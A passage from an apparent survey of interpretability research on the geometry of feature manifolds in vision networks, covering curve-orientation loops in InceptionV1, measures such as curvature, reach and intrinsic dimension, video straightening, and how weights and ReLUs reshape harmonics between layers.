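The straight-line distance between two orientations Δ apart is

‖m(θ + Δ) − m(θ)‖ = √(2 Σ rₙ² (1 − cos nΔ)).

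The straight-line distance between the vectors for two orientations is 1.27 when the orientations are 60 degrees apart and only 1.69 when they are 180 degrees apart, while the distance along the curve rises from 1.62 to 4.86. Beyond 60 degrees, straight-line distance hardly shows how different two orientations are. Someone who used it to cluster the vectors could conclude that the network barely distinguishes a 90-degree difference from a 180-degree one.

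For an unordered cloud of points, one can measure distance along a path of short links between neighbours, as Modell and colleagues did. This often goes wrong because the links are too long and the path cuts across the loop, or because the points are noisy and the path zigzags. With the noise in the example, adding up the 5-degree steps would give about 2.5 times the true length.

The volume element generalizes speed to surfaces. For a manifold with coordinates such as orientation and radius, it is √det g, where g is the matrix of inner products gᵢⱼ = ⟨∂ᵢm, ∂ⱼm⟩, and it gives the area that a small change in both coordinates covers. The reach, which also applies to surfaces, is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. It is 0.66 on the example curve, the inverse of the curvature, and 0.94 on the plain circle, so the extra bends reduce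 how far a vector can be from the curve before its nearest orientation becomes ambiguous.

### Loops and holes

Topology concerns properties that survive any stretching, such as the number of loops. Persistent homology estimates them from a cloud of points. The method links every pair of points closer than some distance ε, fills in each triangle whose three sides are linked, and repeats this as ε grows. A loop is "born" at the ε where links first close around a hole and "dies" at the ε where triangles fill it. Loops that last over a long range of ε probably belong to the manifold, while short-lived ones more likely come from gaps between points. Ma and colleagues count the loops for which death minus birth exceeds a threshold.

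With 72 evenly spaced orientations, the example curve has one loop, born at ε = 0.13 and dying at 1.52. With only ten orientations, the birth moves to 0.89 and the death to 1.60, so the loop's lifetime is about half as long. The noise that made the second differences useless has little effect here because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. It moves the birth to about 0.34 and the death to about 1.55. A loop count is therefore a good first check, but the threshold is in the same units as the activations, so doubling all activations doubles each loop's lifetime and can change the count.

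A loop count also provides limited information. The orientations of a curve and of a straight line have different periods, but each forms one loop, so the count can't distinguish them. In photographs, the loop can disappear because varying intensity fills in the cone between the loop and zero, leaving no hole.

### Choice of metric and rescaling of channels

All the measures except intrinsic dimension, embedding dimension and the true number of loops depend on the scale of the channels, and that scale is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. Researchers also often rescale channels to equal variance before an analysis. The last column of this table shows an extreme case, in which all three planes have equal variance and the total is still 0.89:

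| Measure | Plain circle | Curve manifold | Planes rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Embedding dimension | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Length | 5.93 | 9.71 | 12.81 |
| Curvature | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Straight line, 60° apart | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Straight line, 180° apart | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Loops in the curve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

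Rescaling makes the curve longer but lowers its curvature. It also brings orientations 125 degrees apart closer together (a distance of 1.32) than those 60 degrees apart. A nearest-neighbour graph or persistent homology could then show connections that the original activations lacked.

Multiplying all channels by the same number multiplies lengths by that number and divides curvature by it, so length times curvature doesn't change. For the curve manifold, this product is 14.8 radians, or 2.3 full turns, compared with one full turn for a circle of any size.

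Cosine similarity is another way to remove overall scale. All points on the example curve have the same length, so cosine similarity and straight-line distance rank pairs identically. The rankings differ when intensity varies or when a constant offset moves the loop away from zero. Subtracting the mean re-centres the loop at zero in a balanced sweep, but with photographs the mean depends on which images are in the dataset.

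### Tests on shapes and images of known geometry

Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built a benchmark for such measures. Its simplest manifolds are circles, spheres and tori, whose geometry is known exactly. It also includes extended versions of two image collections, both at 64 × 64 pixels:

| Image set | Contents | Coordinates | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
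| dSprites | squares, ellipses and hearts | scale, rotation and two of position, 16 values each | 196,608 |
| COIL-20 | photographs of 20 objects | 18 turntable views, 16 rotations, 16 scales | 92,160 |

The images form a regular grid, so Koulakis and Seibold estimate volume, scalar curvature and reach from differences between neighbouring images. They prove that the error in the volume and scalar curvature estimates falls with the square of the grid spacing if the manifold is smooth enough. The reach estimate converges more slowly because it is a minimum over pairs of points, so a single bad pair can determine it.

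They compared their curvature estimates with those of an earlier method for unordered points, using spheres of two to four dimensions, a hyperboloid and a torus, with 2,000 to 20,000 points each. Their method was substantially more accurate, even though they chose the other method's settings to minimize its error against the true curvature. The advantage comes from knowing how the points are arranged on a grid, which is a reason to use a designed sweep when possible but doesn't help with points from photographs.

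The images have no known exact values to compare with, so Koulakis and Seibold checked whether the estimates stabilised as the grid became finer. Volume was the most stable. Scalar curvature varied more, and reach had isolated spikes for a few dSprites shapes. A finer grid can also make the curvature estimates worse. For an ellipse that only shifts sideways and rotates, they began to oscillate, because neighbouring images on a fine grid differ mainly in how the shape falls on the pixels. Koulakis and Seibold suggest raising the image resolution along with the grid density, or smoothing the matrix *g* before computing curvature.

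Sweeps of drawn curves carry the same risk. Fel and colleagues' null test uses steps of 0.2 degrees, and rotating a 60-pixel arc about its middle by that much moves its ends by a tenth of a pixel. Steps this small are fine for estimating harmonics, which average over the whole sweep, but too small for second differences. Pixel effects should be somewhat weaker for a curve, though, because its curvature requires two derivatives, while scalar curvature requires three.

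Dimension estimators do well in some tests and badly in others. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight, repeating each experiment 100 times. Placing a five-dimensional sphere in a space of up to 50 dimensions did not affect the estimates, which is reassuring for layers with hundreds of channels. Adding noise raised every estimate, especially those of TwoNN and DANCo, which were among the best methods without noise. As the dimension of the sphere rose to 20, five of the eight underestimated it by more and more. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) tested estimators on generated images of known dimension, showing either squares or blurred spots. The paper's own method was the only one that was consistently accurate for both, though a probabilistic form of PCA was also accurate for the squares. The paper was promoting its method, but the failures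 of the others are still a warning, because the images were far simpler than photographs.

### One manifold or several local pieces

All these measures assume that the points belong to one manifold. A network might represent the same property separately in different settings, for example with one curve for the number of dots and another for the number of raised fingers. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) examines a simpler version of this problem in 46 vision models, using ten changes, including a change in number from two to three. The settings for number were handwritten digits, fingers, dots and rendered scenes of objects.

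Within each setting, they paired images of "two" with similar images of "three" and subtracted one embedding (the model's final vector for an image) from the other. The average of these differences is the setting's direction for the change. They then measured its cosine similarity to individual differences, both in the same setting (leaving out the pair under test) and in the others, and compared the results with those for random pairs. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the direction matched better than chance:

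| Change | Same setting | Different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Two → three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young → old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog → horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Age and animal species carried over well between settings, probably because the visible evidence, such as wrinkles or body shape, is similar across them. Number often did not carry over. In a vision transformer trained to classify images, 8 of the 12 comparisons between settings were no better than chance. In CLIP, which learns from images with captions, all 12 were better than chance, but the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting. Models with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions between settings.

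These results are evidence against one number manifold that adds to whatever else is in the image, at least in the models that failed, but they don't establish that the pieces are separate. On a single curved surface, with number as one coordinate and setting as another, the number direction would also vary from place to place. On the example curve, small steps at 0 and 60 degrees have a cosine similarity of −0.48, although both are on the same loop. The pieces could also have the same shape but point in different directions, and a single step from two to three isn't enough to tell. Comparing the distances among many numbers in each setting would test for a common shape, and images halfway between two settings would help to show whether the pieces connect.

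Both comparisons are easy to make for curves. If drawings and photographs share one curve manifold in InceptionV1, each step around the loop should have the same direction for both. For example, the step from 40 to 45 degrees should have the same direction for a drawn arc as for the rim of a photographed cup.

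## How manifold geometry changes with depth

Researchers have measured dimension, curvature and separation layer by layer to find out how a classifier turns pixels into categories. Most of these studies examine object manifolds or large sets of photographs. They usually represent each image as one point per layer, a vector that joins the activations from all grid positions, so the results apply only indirectly to feature manifolds.

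### The capacity to separate object manifolds

A classifier has to give the same answer for a cup seen from the front and from the side. In 2015, Bakry and colleagues asked whether networks do this by collapsing all views of an object almost to a point, or by preserving the manifold of views and moving different objects' manifolds apart. Accuracy can't distinguish the two, because either change would make the objects easier to classify.

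Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, used a theory that relates separability to geometry. Take P object manifolds in a layer with N neurons, label each manifold A or B at random, and look for a flat boundary with every A on one side and every B on the other. When P and N are large, such a boundary almost always exists if P is below α_c·N, and almost never exists above it. The number α_c is the layer's classification capacity. The theory gives its value in three extreme cases:

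- **Single points:** α_c = 2.
- **M unrelated points per object:** α_c = 2/M.
- **Unbounded D-dimensional subspaces in random directions:** α_c = 1/(D + ½).

With 480 neurons, a flat boundary could separate about 960 points but only 192 planes. Real manifolds have many dimensions but a limited size, and both dimension and size affect how many can be separated.

The theory measures a manifold's effective radius and dimension from its "anchor points". One anchor point from each manifold, or from the convex region around it, determines the best boundary, and this point moves when the labels or the other manifolds change. The effective radius is the spread of a manifold's anchor points relative to the distance between manifold centres, and the effective dimension describes how many directions they spread over. A manifold has about the same capacity as a ball with that radius and dimension. The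 effective dimension differs from the intrinsic dimension because it depends on which parts of the manifold limit classification.

Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to ImageNet classes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 50 classes at a time. In AlexNet, for the highest-scoring tenth of each class's images, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Relative to randomly grouped images, capacity rose about tenfold, mostly in the last few layers. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these changes.

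The fall in dimension increased capacity more than the fall in radius did. Balls with each layer's measured dimension but the original radius had between 55% and 90% of the full capacity, while using the measured radius with the original dimension improved capacity only slightly. The centres of different classes also became less correlated with each other in deeper layers, which increased capacity further.

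The dimension rose in some intermediate layers instead of falling steadily, and the participation ratio rose too. This is partly because ReLUs usually increased the dimension, though they reduced the radius and the correlation between centres. Pooling reduced the dimension and radius but usually increased the correlation.

Cohen and colleagues also made smooth manifolds by gradually shifting or shearing single photographs. For shifts, the effective dimension dropped sharply after the first convolutional layer. For the largest distortions, capacity rose almost 100-fold from the pixels to the last hidden layer. These results suggest that a trained classifier shrinks object manifolds and moves them apart. AlexNet's classes had not collapsed to single points, though, because their radius was still 0.8 times the typical distance between centres.

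Low dimension isn't necessary for separation, either. In *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex*, Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell (2024) compared 492 networks by how well they predicted brain activity in people looking at scenes. The best predictors had high-dimensional but well-separated object manifolds, which preserved more of the variation among images of the same category. Because this comparison is between networks, dimension could still fall from layer to layer within one. But the result is evidence against treating stronger compression as a sign of a better visual representation, at least when representations are judged by their similarity to the brain.

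### Intrinsic dimension that seems to rise and then fall

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of sets of photographs in each layer of several image classifiers. The estimates rose in the early layers and then gradually fell, a pattern they called a hunchback. According to Kaufman and Azencot's summary of this work in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, the dimension was also strongly related to the network's performance.

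The rise in the estimates can't reflect a rise in true intrinsic dimension, because Schulte and Rügamer proved that ordinary layers cannot increase it. Their proof also covers unions of manifolds, such as images from many classes that each have a separate manifold. Mixing classes can't be the only reason the estimates rise, since they still rose when Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of individual ImageNet classes in a ResNet-34.

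They traced the rise to distances between neighbouring points. As signals pass through the early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratio gets closer to 1. Suppose every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.2. The maximum likelihood version of TwoNN gives a dimension of 1/log 1.2, or about 5.5. If both distances grow by 2, to 3 and 3.2, the estimate rises to 15.5. Multiplying both by the same factor would leave the estimate unchanged, so larger activations alone can't produce the hunchback.

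The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the variances along the principal components, which is high when many directions have similar variance. Schulte and Rügamer examined this most closely in language models but found a similar match in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They conclude that the hunchback probably reflects how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. Their evidence is that the two curves look alike, which doesn't establish what causes the spread.

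*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes one possible cause of the early rise in estimated dimension. If one coordinate of a manifold varies much more than the others, a finite sample looks like a line and its estimated dimension is close to 1. A layer that shrinks this coordinate exposes the others, and the estimate rises. In photographs, this coordinate might be overall brightness. In convolutional networks trained on the paper's synthetic data, the estimate fell steadily with depth, so not every network shows the early rise.

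### Straightening of videos

A video traces a path through a layer's activation space, with one point per frame. The layer "straightens" the video if the path's curvature, the average angle between successive frame-to-frame steps, is smaller than for the raw pixels. If the path were straight, the next frame's representation would be easy to predict by continuing in the same direction.

The idea comes from neuroscience. After finding that human perception straightens natural videos, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect in the primary visual cortex of macaques (*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, 2021). They showed the frames in random order, put the neural responses back in sequence and estimated their curvature. Across 127 combinations of video and neural population, responses to natural videos were typically 9.9 degrees straighter than in a control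 that preserved the pixels' curvature. But artificial videos that faded from the first frame to the last, and so were straight in pixel space, became 24.4 degrees more curved.

In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues compared many networks and found that natural videos followed more curved paths in the final representations of standard image classifiers than in pixel space. This was true of convolutional networks and vision transformers, including one trained without labels by the DINO method. Most classifiers with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes, straightened the videos instead.

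Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, tested the effect of training more directly by keeping the architecture fixed. They compared versions of ResNet-50 that were untrained, trained with or without labels, or trained on images altered in different ways. Curvature dropped in the earliest layers of most versions, but it stayed low in later layers only in those trained on adversarial images or images with random noise. The standard network was 75% accurate on clean images, compared with 48% to 63% for the adversarially trained versions and 11% to 39% for those trained with noise, so straightening is evidently not a by-product of learning to classify photographs well.

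The change in curvature also depends on the task. Harrington and colleagues tested 12 networks that assign each pixel to an object or region, and all of them increased curvature, even after adversarial training. Three versions of a network that predicts the next frame of a video had about the same curvature at the output as at the input. Both tasks require an output that follows the changes from frame to frame, so a much straighter path would not help.

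Curvature changes differently in networks that process several frames together. In *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025) tested 19 action-recognition networks on 1,102 three-second videos. Several of the 13 convolutional networks straightened the videos in their late layers, usually after curvature had risen in the early and middle layers, but none of the six transformers did. In a follow-up, *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2026) attribute the effect in convolutional networks to training.

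Zonneveld and colleagues also shuffled each video's features in time. In transformers where every time step can attend to every other, the path through the features was often no less curved in the correct order than in a random one. The researchers suggest that combining information from nearby frames, as three-dimensional convolutions do, is important for straightening.

### What the angle between frames measures

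The angle between successive steps can be large even when the underlying manifold bends gently, because small unrelated changes from frame to frame push it towards 120 degrees. Successive steps share a point, which is the end of one and the start of the next. If the frames' vectors were independent random points, this overlap would give the two steps a cosine similarity of −½, which is an angle of 120 degrees.

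In the simplified curve manifold with three harmonics, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per channel raises the angle for 5-degree steps from about 12 degrees to about 105. For 20-degree steps, the angle with the same noise is only about 67 degrees, because each step is longer relative to the noise. A high angle therefore doesn't show whether the manifold bends or the activations are noisy.

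*Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) measured curvature over the first 50 frames of each sufficiently long video in the DAVIS collection. The average was 103 degrees for DINOv2 and 75 degrees for the paper's own model, CroBo, which means that CroBo's successive changes are more consistent in direction. DINOv2's higher value could come from a smooth manifold with some variation from frame to frame, as in the example.

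*What, Where, and How* (2026) studied two video transformers, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2, and found that their features traced smooth curves during clips with a moving camera. Information about the camera's motion was concentrated in the middle and late layers. These findings are compatible with the lack of straightening in action-recognition transformers, because a smooth path can still be curved. The action-recognition transformers were also trained differently, and their curvature was measured relative to pixels.

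### Curvature around individual photographs

Kaufman and Azencot measured curvature in small neighbourhoods around individual photographs instead of along videos. They trained three VGG and three ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. For each image, they broke each colour channel into components and made 1,024 slightly altered copies, each with a different combination of the ten weakest components removed. They passed the copies through the network and fitted a curved surface to their activations in each layer.

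Kaufman and Azencot averaged the absolute values of the manifold's principal curvatures, which measure how much it bends in different directions. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.00016 for the input pixels. It rose steeply in the first layers, stayed at around 0.1 through most of the network and jumped to 3.0 at the output. All six architectures they tested showed the same three stages.

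The very low value at the start is mostly a result of the method. Each copy equals the original minus some combination of fixed patterns, so the copies all lie in a flat subspace of pixel space. Any ReLU layer that affects them is likely to bend the patch. Untrained VGG networks showed a similar rise in their early layers, which supports this explanation. We can therefore learn little about the effects of training from the initial rise.

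In the later layers, curvature did depend on training. In untrained VGG networks, it fell sharply in the second half and was almost zero at the end. In untrained ResNets, it stayed constant until the last layer, where it dropped sharply. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the trained networks' high curvature at the output.

The size of the final jump is harder to interpret because the average includes every direction perpendicular to the surface. ResNet-18 has 512 values in its last hidden layer but only ten outputs for CIFAR-10. If a curve bent equally sharply in both layers, but in only one perpendicular direction, its average could be about 57 times as large at the output (511 directions against 9). This is an extreme case, but it exceeds the measured jump of roughly thirtyfold. The change in the number of directions could also help explain why the jump was smaller on CIFAR-100,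 which has 100 outputs.

Kaufman and Azencot found that more accurate networks had a larger jump relative to their average curvature. One of their tests used between 10 and 100 of the CIFAR-100 classes. Tasks with fewer classes are easier, so if these networks also had fewer outputs, the averaging could create some of the correlation. This objection applies less to their comparison of four ways to train ResNet-50, where the relative jump was 8 without regularization (techniques that limit overfitting) and 13 or 14 with it, in line with accuracy. The jump also grew as a ResNet-18 improved during training.

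One of those techniques, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. It reduced curvature about tenfold in most layers but hardly changed the relative jump, so the amount of curvature in the middle of a network is a poor predictor of accuracy. The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension, which Ansuini and colleagues had taken as a sign of curvature, didn't follow the measured curvature from layer to layer.

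### Flattening and growing curvature

Researchers often describe depth as flattening or untangling object manifolds, which seems to conflict with curvature that rises towards the output. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different sets of points in different units. The table gives the typical pattern in trained image classifiers:

| Measure | Points | Change with depth | If all activations are 10 times larger |
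|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN dimension | many photographs | rises, then falls | no change |
| Effective radius and dimension | images of one class | fall overall | no change |
| Angle between frames | one video | ends above the pixels' angle | no change |
| Principal curvature | altered copies of one photograph | rises, levels off, rises | 10 times smaller |

Shrinking class manifolds can make them both easier to separate and more curved, while leaving other geometric measures unchanged. Suppose every class manifold shrinks to half its size while its centre stays in place. Its effective radius halves, so capacity rises, and its curvature doubles, because a smaller circle bends more sharply. The nearest-neighbour ratios and the angles between successive steps within a class don't change.

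Contraction probably explains only a small part of the measured rise in curvature. AlexNet's radius fell from about 1.4 to 0.8, and shrinking a manifold by that factor would make it only 1.75 times as curved. Differences in activation scale between layers also affect the curvature of a patch, but not the effective radius, which is measured relative to the distance between centres. Multiplying curvature by length would correct for scale on a single curve, but the published curvature profiles don't include such a correction.

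Manifolds can also become separable without changing shape. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling*, distinguish flattening a manifold from placing it in a space with more dimensions. For example, no straight line separates two concentric circles in a plane. If a layer adds each point's distance from the centre as a third coordinate, the circles move to different heights and a plane can separate them. Each circle keeps its original curvature. Li and Wang's general theory is a conjecture, but the example shows that growing separability doesn't imply flattening.

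How curvature changes with depth also depends on the kind of network. Kaufman and Azencot cite a 2015 study that found flattening with depth, but it used deep belief networks, an older type of model, and estimated curvature from paths between neighbouring points, which can be unreliable when the data are sparse. They also cite a 2016 study in which a circular path became more curved as it passed through networks with random weights, the opposite of what happened in Kaufman and Azencot's own untrained VGGs. The size of the random weights may explain the difference, since it can determine whether a layer moves nearby points together or apart.

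### From whole classes to single features

None of these measurements shows what happens to a feature such as curve orientation. Suppose the manifold for cups becomes half as large from one layer to the next. The layer might have halved the contribution of every curve's orientation. It might have preserved orientation and reduced the contribution of texture or background. Or it might have combined several curves into a response to the whole rim, so the individual orientations are no longer available. The effective radius could be the same in all three cases. Cohen and colleagues say their work did not address how a network represents physical variables such as an object's pose.

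Smooth manifolds made by shifting or shearing an image come closer to feature manifolds, since the amount of shift or shear is known for every image. But shearing a photograph changes the angles of many edges at once, and shifting it moves every edge to new grid positions, so the resulting path combines changes in many feature manifolds with changes in location. Videos have the same problem, and moving objects and changing light add to it.

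Cohen and colleagues found that the directions in which different classes' manifolds vary became less aligned after the first layers. Later layers may therefore represent variation in a more class-specific way, as the inconsistent number directions found by Sonthalia and colleagues also suggest. If orientation added the same loop to the representations of cups, wheels and dogs, these classes' manifolds should share some directions of variation. Such a loop could still exist despite the lower alignment, because the alignment score covers all sources of variation together, and many of the others could be class-specific.

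To follow orientation itself, a researcher could repeat the sweep of drawn arcs in each layer, so that the loop's length, harmonics and distance from noise always refer to the same feature. Neurons in deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image, so the same arcs should also be shown there inside larger shapes. A loop that disappears for isolated arcs might remain for the edge of a cup. Even if every layer has a loop, only the weights between the layers can show whether each loop comes from the one before it or from other features.

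## How weights turn one layer's manifold into the next

Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so the weights should show how a loop in one layer becomes a loop in the next. The ten curve neurons in mixed3b are the best place to try this. Cammarata and colleagues traced the circuit behind them back to the first layer, then checked their account by hand-writing weights that perform the same function.

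### From edges to curves

Many neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one orientation. Most come in pairs with opposite signs, because a single filter responds only when a particular side of the edge is dark. Neurons in conv2d1 add up the outputs of filters with similar orientations from both halves of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Neurons in conv2d2 combine edges at neighbouring positions into lines and tiny curves. Early curve detectors appear in mixed3a, and the mixed3b neurons combine these with line detectors.

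A summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the rule that connects the stages: each family of detectors has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps to build. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show this for an early curve detector and a mixed3b neuron with the same orientation. A 5×5 grid of weights connects them, and the strong positive weights lie along the curve. The neuron therefore responds most when early detectors of its own orientation are active at several points on one arc. (The difference between "along the tangent" and "along the curve" is small here. Grid positions are 8 pixels apart, and over the 32 pixels from one side of the grid to the other, an arc of radius 60 departs from its tangent by only about 2 pixels.)

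Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show this for four detectors at 90-degree intervals, and the whole grid of weights turns with the neuron's preferred orientation. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so other pairs are messier. The mixed3b neurons also have many small weights whose purpose the researchers don't understand.

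These grids simplify the network slightly. A 1×1 convolution compresses the output of mixed3a into fewer channels before the 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them.

### A network written by hand

If the account is right, someone who knows it should be able to build curve detectors without looking at the network's own weights, and one of the researchers did so. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a short Python program to fill in the weights. It has about 50,000 parameters. The task was manageable because the weights between families of neurons repeat. Two families of ten neurons are connected by 100 grids of weights, but if only relative orientation matters, ten grids and their rotated copies are enough. The Alignment Newsletter estimates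 that, overall, symmetry leaves about 50 times less to understand.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons work less well than the originals when colours and textures vary. The comparison is good evidence that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It doesn't show that the many small weights left out are unimportant, since some of them may make the original neurons robust in photographs.

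A stricter test is to put the artificial neurons into InceptionV1 and measure its accuracy. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the researchers did this and mostly recovered the original performance. The list gives no figure, and the result is hard to judge without one and without knowing how much accuracy the network loses when the curve neurons are removed. If removing ten of the 480 channels barely affects classification, almost any replacement would seem to work. One open problem on the list is how much performance better hand-written detectors, with colour, could recover.

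### What the weights do to each harmonic

Suppose an early layer has units with evenly spaced preferred orientations αₖ and the same symmetric tuning curve f, whose *n*th harmonic has strength aₙ.

Suppose also that the weight from unit *k* to unit *j* of the next layer depends only on the difference between their preferred orientations. The input to unit *j* is then a circular convolution:

yⱼ(θ) = Σₖ w(αⱼ − αₖ) f(θ − αₖ).

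The weights form a circulant matrix, as the averaged products of evenly spaced tuning curves do. With δ = αⱼ − αₖ and *w* the same for δ and −δ, the sine terms cancel again, which leaves

yⱼ(θ) = ŵ₀a₀ + Σₙ ŵₙ aₙ cos n(θ − αⱼ), where ŵₙ = Σ_δ w(δ) cos nδ.

The layer multiplies each harmonic by its own number ŵₙ, which depends only on the weights. In activation space, the *n*th circle of the loop grows or shrinks by a factor of |ŵₙ|, and it also rotates by 180° if ŵₙ is negative. If *w* isn't symmetric, the circle rotates by some other fixed angle.

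A few circuits from the article on equivariance show how different the multipliers can be. The weights below are idealized, with eight orientations for the first four rows and twelve hues for the last:

| Connection | Weights | ŵ₁ | ŵ₂ | ŵ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filters → edges with either side dark | +1 for same and opposite | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour contrast → lines | +1 for parallel, −1 for perpendicular | 0 | 4 | 0 |
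| Early curves → curves | +1 for same, −1 for opposite | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Any orientation → orientation-invariant unit | +1 for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hue → hue | +1 for same, −0.4 for 30° away | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The hue weights increase the higher harmonics relative to the first, which sharpens the tuning. Olah and colleagues found that this inhibition between similar hues is typical of later layers, whereas inhibition in early layers is between very different hues. They suggest that there is less need in later layers to separate colours that are already far apart.

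Weights cannot create a new harmonic, whether or not they have this symmetry. A linear map W takes cos nθ · u + sin nθ · v to cos nθ · Wu + sin nθ · Wv, which still completes *n* cycles per turn of θ. But weights without the symmetry can stretch the circles into ellipses and place different harmonics in overlapping planes.

### How a ReLU bends the loop

A ReLU can create harmonics. If the input to each unit is cos φ, where φ is the angle from its preferred orientation, the loop is a flat circle. After the ReLU, the tuning curve is

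max(cos φ, 0) = 1/π + ½ cos φ + (2/3π) cos 2φ − (2/15π) cos 4φ + …

The first harmonic now accounts for 84% of the variance and the second for 15%, so the loop no longer lies in a plane. The same ReLU applies to every unit, so the family remains a set of rotated copies. The ReLU adds new harmonics only because the units' inputs are negative at some orientations, where it outputs zero.

A negative bias switches units off sooner and strengthens the higher harmonics. For the same flat circle, subtracting a constant so that each unit stops firing 45 degrees from its preferred orientation gives max(cos φ − cos 45°, 0), whose first four harmonics account for 46%, 32%, 16% and 5% of the variance. In the curve block of InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues measured 59%, 18% and 12% for the first three. One ReLU can therefore produce stronger second and third harmonics from a flat circle than those measured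 in InceptionV1, so the higher harmonics needn't come from earlier layers. Whether this happens in InceptionV1 depends on the inputs to its curve neurons, which may already contain higher harmonics.

### A worked case

Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves of the opposite orientation, while those in mixed3b do not. The weights from early to later curves can explain this. Take eight early units, 45 degrees apart, with the tuning curve

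f(φ) = cos²φ · (0.6 + 0.4 cos φ) = 0.3 + 0.3 cos φ + 0.3 cos 2φ + 0.1 cos 3φ.

Each early unit has a response f(φ) to a curve rotated by φ from its preferred orientation, with values of 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and 0.2 at 180°. If each later unit receives a weight of +1 from the early unit with its own orientation and −1 from the one with the opposite orientation, its input is f(φ) − f(φ + 180°) = 0.8 cos³φ. This is 0.8 at the preferred orientation and −0.8 at the opposite one. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the weak response to the opposite orientation disappears.

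The harmonics change as follows, with each one's share of the variance in brackets:

| Harmonic | Early units | After the weights | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1st | 0.30 (47%) | 0.60 (90%) | 0.30 (63%) |
| 2nd | 0.30 (47%) | 0 | 0.20 (29%) |
| 3rd | 0.10 (5%) | 0.20 (10%) | 0.10 (7%) |
| 4th | 0 | 0 | 0.03 (1%) |

Both layers have a strong second harmonic, but the weights completely remove the earlier layer's, and the ReLU creates a new one from the first and third harmonics. If inhibition were half as strong, the weights would multiply odd harmonics by 1.5 and even ones by 0.5, so the later layer's second harmonic would be partly inherited and partly new.

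Transformers can also bend a manifold by combining the outputs of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that many heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku each add part of the curvature of the character-count manifold, because no single head's output varies enough to produce the whole shape.

### Loops that begin and end between layers

The derivation leaves out position, which matters because a curve is an arrangement of edges in space. A 7×7 filter in conv2d0 is too small to detect which way a large curve bends, because an arc of radius 60 pixels departs from a straight line by only about a tenth of a pixel across the filter's width. If the arc is a thin line, the activation vector at its middle is therefore almost the same after the arc is rotated by half a turn, so the loop has hardly any odd harmonics.

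The first harmonic in mixed3b must come from other positions, where the arc's two arms pass at different angles as it rotates. With these positions included, each harmonic still contributes only to the same harmonic if the weights turn in position as well as orientation, but ŵₙ becomes a sum over all positions in the window.

Orientation can appear in a layer even when the input channels have none. High-low frequency detectors combine neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture with no particular orientation. The weights put fine texture on one side of the window and coarse texture on the other, and rotating this pattern gives the next detector in the family. Weights can also remove orientation. A small circle detector combines curves of all orientations, each at its own place around the circle, so its response no longer depends on orientation. Olah and colleagues found this pattern for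 small circles in mixed3a and large ones in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. When the weights combine all orientations in this way, a loop in one layer may have no counterpart in the next.

Part of a manifold can also disappear between layers. Horizontal boundaries between any two colours excite a horizontal line detector, and vertical boundaries inhibit it. The colour contrast neurons represent both hue and orientation, but their connections to this detector pass on only orientation.

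### Showing the same sweep to both layers

The simplest way to match a manifold with its counterpart in the next layer is to show the model arcs drawn at different angles, record both layers' activations for each arc, and pair the points by angle. This assumes that the angle means the same thing in both layers, which may not be true even when the two loops look alike.

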